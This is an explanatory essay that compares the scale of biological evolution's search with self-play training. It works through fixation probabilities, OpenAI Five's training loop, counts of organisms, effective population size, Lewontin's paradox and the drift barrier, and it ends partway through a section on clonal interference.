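# The scale of biological evolution's search compared with self-play training

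## How natural selection and self-play each search for better designs

Biological evolution and self-play training both produce capable agents by trial and error, without anyone specifying in advance how the agents should behave. Evolution acts on populations of organisms, and over billions of years it produced human intelligence. Self-play is a machine-learning method in which a program, usually a neural network, learns by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. A run trains one or a few networks for days or months.

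In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the existence of intelligent animals should make engineers confident that they could build intelligence, much as birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). Comparing how much searching evolution and self-play do requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one.

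### One cycle of natural selection

The cycle starts with mutations, which are small changes to an organism's genome (its full set of genetic material) caused by copying errors and damage. They arise whether or not they would be useful. In an example adapted from Darwin, a mutation gives a wolf slightly longer legs. The wolf runs faster, catches more prey, is less likely to starve and so tends to leave more cubs. Some of the cubs inherit the mutation and benefit in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the general conditions for this process, which the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and parents who contribute more to later generations must tend to have offspring who do so too.

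Biologists measure the benefit of a mutation by its selective advantage, s. Carriers of the mutation have on average (1 + s) times as many offspring as non-carriers. In a wolf population, for example, an s of 0.01 means that carriers raise on average 101 cubs for every 100 raised by the same number of non-carriers.

An advantage of that size does not guarantee that a variant will spread, because luck also affects which wolves breed. A long-legged wolf may drown in a river before it has any cubs. Genetic drift is the change in how common a gene variant is due to chance events like this. Drift is most likely to eliminate a variant while it is rare, and a new mutation begins in a single individual. In the standard model that *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) builds on, a new mutation with a small advantage has about a 37%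 chance of leaving no copies in the next generation. A variant that survives this stage may keep spreading until every member of the population carries it, which biologists call fixation.

The usual formula for the probability that a new mutation reaches fixation is:

probability of fixation ≈ (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe))

N is the census population size, the number of individuals alive at one time. Ne is the effective population size, which is usually smaller and measures how strongly genetic drift acts. This version applies to organisms with one copy of each gene.

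These examples set Ne equal to N for simplicity. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% (s = 0.01) has about a 2% chance of fixation, so roughly 98 of every 100 such mutations disappear. A neutral mutation, which has no effect on the number of offspring, has a chance of 1 in 10,000. In a population of 20, the beneficial mutation has a chance of about 6%, against 5% for a neutral one, because drift almost cancels the advantage. In large populations, a beneficial mutation's chance is about 2s, or less where Ne is smaller than N. Joshi and colleagues found that the odds can be better when the mutation itself enlarges the population. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* centres on a rule of thumb that divides 2s by the variance in offspring number. Under this rule, a species in which a few individuals do most of the breeding loses more of its useful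 mutations.

A mutation that becomes fixed in a population usually changes the organism only slightly. On Darwin's account, a light-sensitive patch becomes an eye only through a great many rounds of selection.

### One cycle of self-play

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one complete game.

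OpenAI Five, with which the company OpenAI beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is a well-documented case. Dota 2 pits two teams of five characters, or heroes, against each other. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, training repeated these steps:

1. Many machines ran games at once. In 80% of the games the latest policy played against itself, and in the other 20% it played against older versions.
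2. The system recorded rewards for winning and for intermediate events such as collecting resources. It subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own.
3. Other machines used the recorded play to calculate a gradient step, a small change to all the weights at once that should make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. After every 32 gradient steps the system published a new version of the weights. The machines running the games picked it up, so the opponent improved along with the player.

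A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. The program has to estimate it from the games it has recorded. The basic estimate, in the form that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, give for two-player games, is the average over episodes of this quantity:

(R − b) × ∇ log π(τ)

R is the outcome for the learning player: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the actions in that episode, τ, more likely under the policy, π. The baseline b is an estimate of the outcome the player could have expected anyway. If whoever moves first wins 70% of games and loses the rest, that player's expected outcome is 0.4. In the average, the direction is then multiplied by 0.6 for a win and by −1.4 for a loss, so the more surprising result has the larger effect.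 OpenAI Five used a more elaborate method from the same family.

One common way to handle the changing opponent, described in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to freeze one agent's policy while the other adapts to it, then swap the roles. With this and other methods, each player keeps facing new problems that no programmer wrote. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues named such a sequence an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They give the example of a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

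An autocurriculum can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock meets an opponent who learns to beat paper, and before long both are back where they started. A related problem is forgetting, where an agent can no longer beat opponents it used to beat. This is one reason to keep older versions of the agent in the pool of opponents.

### How closely the parts correspond

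The two cycles line up roughly as follows.

| Natural selection | Self-play | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Life of one organism | Episode | One trial with an outcome |
| Number of offspring | Reward | The outcome that steers later change |
| Genome | Network weights | What passes from one round to the next |
| Generation | Update of the weights | The step from one round to the next |

All of these pairings are loose, and the pairing of organisms with episodes is the easiest to misuse. An organism is both a trial and a design. Clones aside, each has its own genome, so a population of a million animals tests about a million slightly different genomes at once. An episode is a trial of the network's current weights, so one network playing a thousand games in parallel produces a thousand trials of a single design. In OpenAI Five, replicas with identical weights controlled all five heroes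 on a team, so they count as one design. They acted differently because each received an input identifying its hero and because the policy draws its actions at random from a probability distribution. Some self-play methods keep several distinct policies, which Zhang and colleagues call a policy population. The number of designs is then the number of policies, however many games they play.

A genome holds much less than an adult brain does, whereas a trained network's weights hold everything it has learned. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals begin life with highly structured brain connections, but that the wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to spell out, so the genome must carry it in compressed form. The model in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* accordingly has two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and learning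 within one animal's life as the inner one. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) likens the genome to a program's source code. If that analogy is right, self-play is more like an animal's learning than its evolution, and anyone who compares a training run with the history of life is comparing an inner loop with an outer one.

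In evolution, a useful mutation starts in one animal, must avoid being lost to genetic drift, and then needs many generations to spread through the rest of the population, a process called fixation. In self-play, a gradient step changes the network itself, so every copy that loads the new version has the change at once. Self-play therefore has no real equivalent of fixation. It does have something like drift, because the gradient is estimated from a limited number of games, and noise in that estimate can push the weights the wrong way.

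Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts both kinds of change into one equation. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = (change in frequencies × trait values) + (new frequencies × change in trait values)

Suppose half the wolves in a population have legs 80 cm long and half have legs 90 cm long. If selection shifts the shares to 45% and 55%, the average rises from 85 cm to 85.5 cm, although no wolf's legs have grown. The selection term measures this change, which comes entirely from the shift in shares. A gradient step changes a single list of weights, so there are no shares to shift. Frank shows that the selection term nevertheless becomes a gradient as the variation within a population shrinks towards zero. Selection needs living variants to compare, whereas a gradient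 method can calculate a direction from one design.

Self-play also differs from evolution in what it rewards. Berner and colleagues designed their reward around winning at Dota 2, using team members' knowledge of the game. Nobody designed reproductive success as a test of intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that bigger brains have drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation, that can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour.

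### Counting computation

Since trials differ so much, researchers often compare the two searches by the amount of computation involved, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 takes one FLOP. A job's total computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

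A fruit fly's brain, for example, has about 100,000 neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom give 1,000 FLOP/s as the compute needed to simulate one neuron with a very simple model. At that rate, simulating the whole brain takes 10^8 FLOP/s, so ten seconds of activity takes 10^9 FLOP.

The computation needed to simulate an insect's brain depends far more on the neuron model than on whether the insect is a fly or a honeybee. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, so simulating its brain takes about ten times as much computation as simulating the fly's. Switching from the simple neuron model to an electrically realistic one, which takes 1,200,000 FLOP/s per neuron, multiplies the computation by about a thousand.

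### What is at stake

The historical question is whether evolution produced human intelligence through the sheer number of its trials or through something else, such as a series of small improvements that happened to lead all the way to complex brains. The practical question is what follows, if scale was the cause, for estimates of the computation that general intelligence needs and for the hope that agents competing with one another would develop it in a large enough run.

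People who credit evolution's success to scale do so mainly because natural selection is blind. Mutations arise without foresight, most of the useful ones vanish, and much of selection acts on traits like resistance to parasites. Such a wasteful process would seem to need an enormous number of attempts, and perhaps luck as well. Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario in which workable designs for intelligence are so rare that intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

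Others think that evolution could not have found good designs by brute force. In a 2004 estimate cited by Shulman and Bostrom, Baum very roughly put the number of creatures that have existed on Earth at between 10^30 and 10^40. DNA has a four-letter alphabet, so a stretch of just 67 letters has more than 10^40 possible sequences, and animal genomes run to many millions of letters. On this view, evolution must have succeeded because of how good designs connect to one another or how genomes represent them.

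Someone who attributes evolution's results to the scale of its search may expect engineers to need a comparable amount of computation. The evolution anchor, an estimate based on the computation that animal nervous systems have performed, relies on this idea. Someone who shares Moravec's optimism expects engineers to take shortcuts. For example, they can run their machines on electricity and need not reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy.

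Competition may keep producing better designs because it can create an autocurriculum, a supply of new challenges generated by the competitors themselves. Leibo and colleagues propose that life evolved this way, because each species' innovations changed the environment to which others had to adapt. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues report that agents learned to use tools while playing hide-and-seek. They suggest that competition in open-ended physical worlds could eventually yield an unbounded number of skills relevant to humans. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models trained by self-play on simple text games became better at reasoning outside them, which is evidence that skills can carry over from games to other tasks.

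Sceptics doubt that more of the same competition would keep producing new abilities. Players can cycle through the same strategies, and they may run out of things to learn from a game. Li and colleagues, who also train language models by self-play, had an AI model write 26 new games because they saw the supply of games as a bottleneck. They cite studies in which adding new environments improved generalisation more reliably than using more computation on a fixed set.

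## How many organisms evolution has had, and how many of them counted

The widest count includes every cell that has ever lived. The earth scientist Peter Crockford and his colleagues put it at between 10^39 and 10^40, based on how much carbon living things have taken up. Plants, algae and cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) now build about 200 billion tons of carbon into living matter each year, and oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits give a rough idea of the rate in earlier ages. From these deposits and other evidence, the team estimated that living things have taken up about 10^20 tons of carbon since the first cells appeared, at least 3.8 billion years ago. They then worked out how many cells the modern world supports for a given amount of carbon uptake, and applied that ratio to the past.

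The ratio may have been different in the past, but a rough check gives a total within Crockford's range. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998) estimated in *Prokaryotes* that about 1.7 × 10^30 new cells form each year. At that rate, 3.8 billion years would produce about 6.5 × 10^39 cells. This total is probably somewhat high because it assumes that early life was as productive as life is now.

### From microbes to the human lineage

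Most organisms are prokaryotes, which are single-celled and have no nucleus. Whitman and colleagues estimated how many are alive at one time by multiplying the density of cells in samples by the size of each habitat. The top 200 metres of the open ocean, for example, contain 7.2 × 10^22 millilitres of water with about 500,000 cells in each millilitre, which gives 3.6 × 10^28 cells. The total for the oceans, soils and deep sediments was 4–6 × 10^30 prokaryotes.

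Whitman and colleagues placed more than half of their total, about 3.5 × 10^30 cells, in sediment below the sea floor, based on a small number of samples mostly from the Pacific. According to *Size and Carbon Content of Sub-seafloor Microbial Cells at Landsort Deep*, Kallmeyer and colleagues later used a larger set of samples, including some from sediments with very few cells under the nutrient-poor centres of the oceans. They estimated 2.9 × 10^29 cells below the sea floor. Replacing Whitman's sea-floor figure with this one, and leaving the rest of his estimate unchanged, gives a world total of between 1 and 3 × 10^30. BioNumbers' *Number of cells of bacteria and archaea estimated to inhabit Earth*, an entry in a Harvard reference database, gives about 10^30, as does Crockford.

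The correction makes little difference to the history of evolution, because buried cells rarely divide. New mutations arise mainly when cells copy their DNA, so the number of cells produced each year matters more than the number alive. Whitman and colleagues put the average turnover time below the surface at 1,000 to 2,000 years. On their figures, subsurface prokaryotes produce about 3 × 10^27 new cells a year. The microbes in the guts of cattle, sheep, goats and pigs produce about 2 × 10^27, although they are only about a millionth as numerous. Roughly nine-tenths of all new cells form in the ocean's upper waters.

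Animals are far rarer. Shulman and Bostrom use a figure of 10^19 insects, which goes back to a 1952 source. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimated that there are about 10^19, give or take a factor of two, soil arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. They collected about 7,000 measurements from soil and leaf litter at some 500 sites, then multiplied the average density in each type of landscape by its area. Densities ranged from about 1,000 animals per square metre in deserts to about 200,000 in northern forests.

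More than 95% of these are mites and springtails, tiny animals that are not insects, and the arthropods living above ground add little to the number. That leaves at most about 10^18 land insects, so the older figure is probably at least ten times too high. The new estimate has weaknesses too, because researchers sampled mostly in rich countries and in seasons when the animals are abundant.

The human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees roughly 6 million years ago. At 25 years a generation, that is 240,000 generations. Geneticists often use an effective population size, Ne, of 10,000 for humans and their ancestors. Multiplying the two gives:

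240,000 generations × 10,000 = 2.4 × 10^9 effective lives

This is less than a third of the number of people alive today. Real populations are usually larger than Ne, however, so each effective life usually corresponds to more than one individual. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of humans alive at any time before farming at under 10 million. If that ceiling held for the whole 6 million years, at most 2.4 × 10^12 individuals lived in the lineage.

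| What is counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that have ever lived | 10^39 to 10^40 | Carbon uptake over Earth's history (Crockford) |
| Prokaryotes alive now | 1–3 × 10^30 | Cell densities × habitat volumes (Whitman and colleagues, with the later sea-floor correction) |
| Soil arthropods alive now | about 10^19 | Field samples × land area (Rosenberg and colleagues) |
| Individuals in the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | under 2.4 × 10^12 | Ceiling of 10 million alive at a time |
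| Effective lives in the same lineage | 2.4 × 10^9 | Ne of 10,000 |

The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had a capable brain, so a count that starts six million years ago leaves out most of the brain's evolution. Starting with early vertebrates 500 million years ago, and assuming one generation a year and an Ne of 100,000, gives 5 × 10^13 effective lives. The generation time and Ne are guesses, but even if the result is a thousand times too low, the true total is still more than 20 orders of magnitude below the number of cells that have ever lived.

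Whether the other organisms counted depends on what kind of influence matters. A useful mutation in a beetle 5 million years ago had no realistic way of entering the human genome. Genes sometimes cross between species, mostly among bacteria, and the mitochondria in human cells descend from bacteria that another cell took in. But for the most part, only human ancestors and the members of their species that competed and bred with them took part in the search that changed the human genome. All other organisms were part of the environment. Cyanobacteria filled the air with the oxygen that large active animals need to live, and parasites, prey and predators determined which of the ancestors' traits were useful. Someone rerunning only the search could leave out most of these organisms if an environment that takes less computation to simulate presented the same problems.

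### Far too few organisms to try every genome

Even the largest of these totals is tiny compared with the number of possible genomes. A DNA sequence of length L has 4^L possible versions, so a fairly short gene of 1,000 letters has about 10^602. If each of 10^40 cells had carried a different version of that gene, they would have covered one in 10^562 of the possibilities. For the roughly 3 billion letters of the human genome, the number of possible sequences has about 1.8 billion digits.

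This mismatch is why the computer scientist Eric Baum ruled out a brute-force search. Palermo (2020), discussing Baum's book, gives Baum's estimate as roughly 10^35 creatures in the process that led to humans, which is in the middle of the range above. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum didn't consider that the same search could have run on many planets. But the exact figure hardly matters, because even 10^30 Earths with 10^40 organisms each could try only all the possible sequences of 116 DNA letters.

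If much of a genome does little, 4^L overstates the number of designs. Palermo reports that Baum allowed for this and thought the human genome's effective content might be about 10 megabytes, compared with 750 megabytes for the full sequence. The number of possible combinations in 10 megabytes still has about 24 million digits.

The argument proves that evolution sampled almost none of the possible genomes, but a search can succeed with a tiny sample if good designs are common enough. A person who draws a thousand tickets from a barrel of a trillion will probably win something if one ticket in a hundred carries a prize. The conclusion that evolution needed more than luck and a large number of tries also depends on genomes for complex animals being extremely rare among random sequences. The count of sequences does not establish this, but it is very plausible, since almost any random string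 of letters would fail to produce a living cell.

Evolution can thoroughly search small changes to genomes that already work. Each of the 3 billion letters in the human genome can change into three others, so there are about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. About 130 million babies are born each year, each with about 70 new mutations. That is about 9 billion new mutations a year, enough for each possible single-letter change to arise about once a year on average. Even with an effective population of 10,000, each change would have arisen about 19 times since the split from chimpanzees.

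The human lineage has had far too few lives to try every pair of single-letter changes as new mutations, since there are about 4 × 10^19 such pairs. Microbes can try larger combinations. Whitman and colleagues calculated that, among the bacteria in the ocean's upper waters that feed on organic matter, any gene they all share undergoes four mutations in a single cell division about once every 24 minutes. But a gene of 1,000 letters can undergo four changes in more than 3 × 10^12 ways, and at one attempt every 24 minutes, trying them all without repeats would take about 150 million years. An improvement that needs ten specific changes is out of reach unless some of the intermediate versions survive and spread. In animals with small populations, the same is usually true of improvements that need only two or three.

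### What effective population size measures

Ne is the size of an idealised population that would show as much genetic drift as the real one. In the ideal population, numbers stay constant, mating is random, and every adult has the same chance of being a parent of each new offspring. If a fraction p of the gene copies are of one variant, luck changes that fraction from one generation to the next with a variance of:

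p(1 − p) / 2N

In an ideal population of N individuals, the variance of the chance change in a variant's frequency p over one generation is p(1 − p)/(2N). The 2 is there because each individual carries two copies of each gene. For a variant at 50% in a population of 50, the variance is 0.0025, so a typical change is about 5 percentage points. If a variant at the same frequency in a herd of 1,000 deer has chance changes of that size, the herd's effective population size (Ne) is 50.

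Several things push Ne below the census size. One is fluctuation in numbers. Over t generations with population sizes N1 to Nt, the long-run value is approximately the harmonic mean:

Ne ≈ t / (1/N1 + 1/N2 + … + 1/Nt)

Suppose a population has 10,000 members for nine generations and crashes to 100 for one. The ordinary average is 9,010, but the harmonic mean is about 917. The single generation of 100 causes most of the drift, because variants lost in the crash do not come back when numbers recover.

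The crown-of-thorns sea star, which eats coral on the Great Barrier Reef, has more extreme population swings than that. Its density can exceed 1,500 adults per hectare during an outbreak and fall to about 3 a few years later. *High germline mutation rates, but not extreme population outbreaks, influence genetic diversity* (Popovic, Bergeron and colleagues, 2024) combines 32 years of field surveys with genetic data and estimates an Ne of about 70,000 to 180,000, roughly a twentieth to a two-hundredth of the census population. The outbreaks had little influence on the species' long-term genetic diversity.

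An unequal number of breeding males and females also lowers Ne. With Nm males and Nf females:

Ne = 4 × Nm × Nf / (Nm + Nf)

If 10 stags and 90 hinds breed, the effective population size (Ne) is 36, although there are 100 deer. Half of every fawn's genes come from its father, so the 10 stags have a large influence on which variants survive.

More generally, Ne falls when some individuals leave many more offspring than others. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, gives the approximation:

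Ne / N ≈ 1 / (variance in reproductive success)

Reproductive success is scaled here so that the average is 1. If only luck determines how many offspring each animal leaves, the variance is about 1 and Ne equals N. If one animal in a thousand leaves a thousand times the average and the rest leave none, the variance is 999 and Ne is about a thousandth of N. Something like this happens in marine animals that release huge numbers of eggs, nearly all of which die. For the Pacific oyster, Buffalo cites an Ne/N ratio of about one in a million. Surveys across species give an average ratio of around 0.1, with a lot of uncertainty.

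### Estimating Ne from genetic diversity

Geneticists can rarely watch drift for long enough to measure Ne directly, so they often infer it from the variation that a population carries. The usual measure is π, the fraction of DNA letters at which two randomly chosen copies of the genome differ. For stretches of DNA on which selection has no effect:

π ≈ 4 × Ne × μ

where μ is the chance that a given letter mutates in one generation. The reasoning is that two copies have a common ancestor on average 2Ne generations back. Mutations have been accumulating along both lines of descent since then, so the expected number of differences per letter is 2 × 2Ne × μ.

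In humans, π is about 0.001 and μ is about 1.2 × 10^−8, so Ne is about 21,000. Older estimates of the mutation rate were roughly twice as high, which gave the familiar estimate of 10,000. With an Ne of 21,000, the human lineage has had about 5 × 10^9 effective lives since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. This Ne is an average over roughly 2Ne generations, or about a million years, so the recent growth of the human population has barely affected it. If Ne were 8 billion, the formula would predict 384 differences per letter, which is impossible because even two random sequences differ at only three letters in four.

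In the sea star study, Popovic and colleagues used the same formula more directly. They sequenced the genomes of seven pairs of parents and two offspring from each pair, and looked for DNA letters in the offspring that neither parent carried. This gave a mutation rate of 9.1 × 10^−9, so they could calculate Ne without borrowing a rate from another species.

### Lewontin's paradox

The most abundant species are not vastly more genetically diverse than rare ones, as they would be if Ne rose in proportion to the number of animals. Lewontin pointed out this mismatch in 1974, and biologists call it Lewontin's paradox.

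Buffalo compared population size with genetic diversity across 172 kinds of animals. Most species have never been counted, so he predicted each one's population density from its body size and multiplied by the area of its range. The method is crude, and for the Eurasian lynx, which numbers about 50,000, it gives a figure about a hundred times too high. But the estimated population sizes span 12 orders of magnitude, so errors of that size cannot hide the pattern. Diversity in the same animals spans only about three orders of magnitude, from roughly 0.01% to 10% of DNA letters. Mutation rates cannot explain the gap, because they vary only about tenfold between animals.

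Diversity does increase somewhat with population size. After accounting for similarities between related species, Buffalo found a slope between 0.03 and 0.11 on logarithmic scales, where proportional growth would give a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.1, a population ten billion times larger has only ten times the diversity.

A leading explanation is linked selection, in which selection on one gene removes variation from the DNA around it. When a useful mutation spreads quickly, the variants near it spread too and displace other versions of that stretch of DNA. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the variants near it. Both effects should be stronger in very large populations, as the explanation requires.

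To test this, Buffalo gave every species the strength of selection that geneticists have estimated for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, where linked selection is thought to be especially strong. For species with roughly 10,000 to 10 million members, predicted diversity was still far above what biologists observe, because these animals shuffle their DNA enough between generations to separate most neighbouring genes. Linked selection could lower the predicted diversity of populations above about 10^12, but only under assumptions that do not fit the fruit fly data. With selection ten times stronger, predicted diversity was too low in the most abundant species, and selection in the rarer ones had to be implausibly strong.

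Buffalo thinks this supports the idea that past population crashes, expansions and recolonisations keep diversity low. But he did not model those events, and his calculation left out some forms of selection, such as selection that changes with the seasons.

Part of the paradox may come from how researchers measure genetic diversity. They usually find differences by lining up short pieces of DNA against one reference genome for the species. This method misses pieces that the reference lacks or that differ too much to line up. In *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin’s paradox*, Roberts and Josephs (2024) cut the DNA of 27,488 plants from 112 species into overlapping stretches of 30 letters, called k-mers, and compared which stretches different plants had, without using a reference. If two plants each have 100 distinct stretches and share 80, they have 120 distinct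 stretches between them, so they differ by 1 − 80/120, or a third.

The relationship between population size and diversity was about 3 to more than 20 times steeper with k-mers than with the standard method, depending on the measures used. Only the k-mer relationship held after a correction for genome size. This is good evidence that earlier studies underestimated diversity in abundant plants, but it does not remove the paradox. Many of the 112 species are also crops whose numbers have changed greatly under cultivation.

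In the comparison with self-play, counting organisms therefore greatly exaggerates some of the differences between species. Roberts and Josephs give the example of *Drosophila simulans*, a fruit fly with an estimated population above 10^14 and a genetic diversity of only about 1%. At the usual range of animal mutation rates, that diversity corresponds to an effective population size (Ne) between about 250,000 and 2.5 million. There are therefore at least 40 million of these flies for each member of an ideal population with the same genetic drift.

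### The drift barrier

A small Ne also limits selection's ability to make small improvements. When a variant's advantage is much smaller than 1/Ne, its fate depends more on chance than on its usefulness. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier.

The earlier formula for fixation in organisms with one copy of each gene shows where the barrier lies. The table compares the chance of fixation of a mutation that changes the number of offspring by one in 100,000 with that of a neutral mutation, assuming N equals Ne.

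| Ne | If the mutation helps | If the mutation harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 times the neutral chance | 0.99 times |
| 10,000 | 1.10 times | 0.90 times |
| 100,000 | 2.3 times | 0.31 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20 times | 0.00000004 times |

Slightly harmful mutations of this size become fixed nearly as often as neutral ones in a population with an Ne of 10,000, but practically never in one with an Ne of a million. Selection can therefore refine organisms more finely in larger populations, apart from any effect population size has on the speed of adaptation.

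Mutation rates may be an example. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection should favour accurate DNA copying, but each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Improvement stops once the benefit falls below the barrier. The theory predicts higher mutation rates in species with a small Ne, and Popovic and colleagues found that the sea star fits this prediction. Its Ne is lower than its abundance would suggest, and its mutation rate is higher than those measured in other invertebrates and closer to those of vertebrates. However, this is only one species, and its fairly long generations could also explain the high rate.

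This makes diversity harder to use as a guide to Ne. If very large populations evolve lower mutation rates, π will rise more slowly than Ne, which would explain part of Lewontin's paradox. It can explain only a small part, because mutation rates vary only about tenfold among animals.

### Complex genomes in small populations

Lynch and Conery (2003), in *The Origins of Genome Complexity*, compared species from bacteria to mammals, using genetic diversity as a guide to effective population size (Ne). As Ne fell, genomes tended to become larger, with more introns (stretches that interrupt genes and that cells cut out before using the instructions) and more mobile DNA, which copies itself around the genome. If evolution needed a large Ne to build complicated things, we would expect the opposite pattern, with bacteria having the most elaborate genomes.

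Their explanation relies on the drift barrier. An extra intron is slightly harmful because it adds places where a mutation can break the gene. In a huge bacterial population, selection removes it. In a small animal population, the harm is below the barrier, so the intron can become fixed by chance. Some of this surplus DNA later becomes useful, for instance by controlling when genes are active. On this account, large organisms have complicated genomes partly because selection on them was weak.

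The main objection is statistical. Mammals resemble one another in both genome size and Ne because they inherited much from a common ancestor, so counting each mammal as separate evidence exaggerates the case. Whitney and Garland (2010), in *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, reanalysed the data to account for the family tree and found no significant relationship. Buffalo's results suggest that the worry is justified, because vertebrates and their close relatives cluster at low diversity and small population sizes in his data, while arthropods cluster elsewhere. He did find that species with smaller populations tend to have larger genomes, which fits Lynch and Conery's idea but does not establish the cause.

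Genetic diversity also gives an Ne for perhaps the last million years in a species like ours, whereas the differences between mammal and bacterial genomes go back much further. The rule does not hold among bacteria either. Kuo, Moran and Ochman (2009), in *The Consequences of Genetic Drift for Bacterial Genome Complexity*, found that bacteria subject to stronger drift have smaller genomes, probably because bacterial mutations tend to delete DNA and weak selection fails to protect useful genes.

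Lynch and Conery's work gives a reason to doubt that more organisms always means better results. If they are right, weak selection could supply raw material that strong selection would have discarded. Their work does not show whether the evolution of intelligence needed any of that material, and a larger genome does not necessarily make an organism more intelligent. Onions have several times as much DNA as humans.

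### Why diversity can undercount the search

The small values of Ne in this discussion can understate the current supply of new mutations. They are mostly estimates based on genetic diversity, which stays low for a very long time after a population crash. That supply depends on how many offspring are produced now, so it recovers as soon as the population does.

The usual estimate of Ne for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, based on its genetic diversity, is about a million. Suppose resistance to an insecticide requires one specific DNA letter to change to another, and this happens once in a billion copies. With two copies per fly, a million flies would produce the mutation about once every 500 generations, and drift would eliminate it most of the time. A billion flies would produce it about twice per generation.

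Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation at Single Sites*, studied *Ace*, a gene in which a few single-site mutations protect the fly against common insecticides. Resistant versions, including some that combine several mutations, had arisen quickly and repeatedly within individual populations. For that to happen in the few decades since farmers began using these insecticides, the effective population supplying the mutations had to be at least 100 times larger than the usual estimate. Buffalo notes more generally that some observed adaptations are too fast for the effective population size (Ne) that genetic diversity implies.

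The relevant population size depends on how long a mutation takes to spread. In a population of a million, a variant with a 10% advantage needs roughly 300 generations, or about 30 years for a fruit fly. It can spread between two population crashes and so be unaffected by them. A variant with a 0.1% advantage takes about 30,000 generations, or some 3,000 years, and is likely to go through several crashes. The long-run Ne is therefore a better guide for weak advantages. For strong ones, the number of animals alive at the time is a better guide, at least until useful mutations become so common that they compete with one another.

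In the human lineage too, the figure of 2.4 × 10^9 effective lives is relevant to how well selection could pick out slight improvements over 6 million years. But it undercounts the genomes that evolution produced, because every child carried new mutations, including children born into groups that later died out. The surveys Buffalo cites average one effective individual for every ten real ones. At that ratio, about 2.4 × 10^10 individuals would have lived in the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

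## How the speed of adaptation depends on population size

Doubling a population's size doubles the number of new mutations it produces each generation. This roughly doubles the speed of adaptation in a small population, but may increase it only slightly in a large one, because useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete and most are lost. Biologists call this effect interference, or clonal interference in organisms that reproduce without sex.

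### When useful mutations are rare

Let U be the average number of new beneficial mutations per genome per generation. A population of N then produces N × U of them each generation. Each has a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation, so:

beneficial mutations fixed per generation ≈ 2NUs

In a population of N individuals, where each acquires beneficial mutations at a rate U per generation, about 2NUs of these mutations per generation go on to spread through the whole population. Each one raises fitness, the expected number of offspring, by a fraction s, so average fitness grows by about 2NUs² per generation, in proportion to N.

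*The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment on bacteria in which the rate of useful mutations, U, was about 10^-5 per individual per generation and their fitness advantage, s, was about 0.01. At those values, a population of 1,000 produces one useful mutation every 100 generations. Only one in 50 survives drift, so a successful mutation appears about every 5,000 generations. It then needs roughly 230 generations to become common. Most of the time between adaptations is therefore the wait for a successful mutation, which halves if the population doubles.

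In a population of 10,000, a useful mutation that goes on to spread appears every 500 generations and takes about 460 generations to become common. The next one often starts to spread before the last has finished, so the simple formula begins to fail.

### Interference without sex

Suppose one bacterium acquires a mutation that helps it absorb sugar, while another acquires one that helps it tolerate acid. Without sex, their descendants form separate lineages, and no cell can have both advantages unless one lineage independently acquires the other's mutation. Usually one lineage displaces the other, whose useful mutation is then lost.

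Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, calculated how fast such a population improves if every useful mutation has the same advantage, s. At any time, most cells carry close to the average number of useful mutations, and a few carry several more. Almost all cells in later generations descend from those few. A useful mutation in an average cell is lost, because the descendants of fitter cells will replace that cell's descendants.

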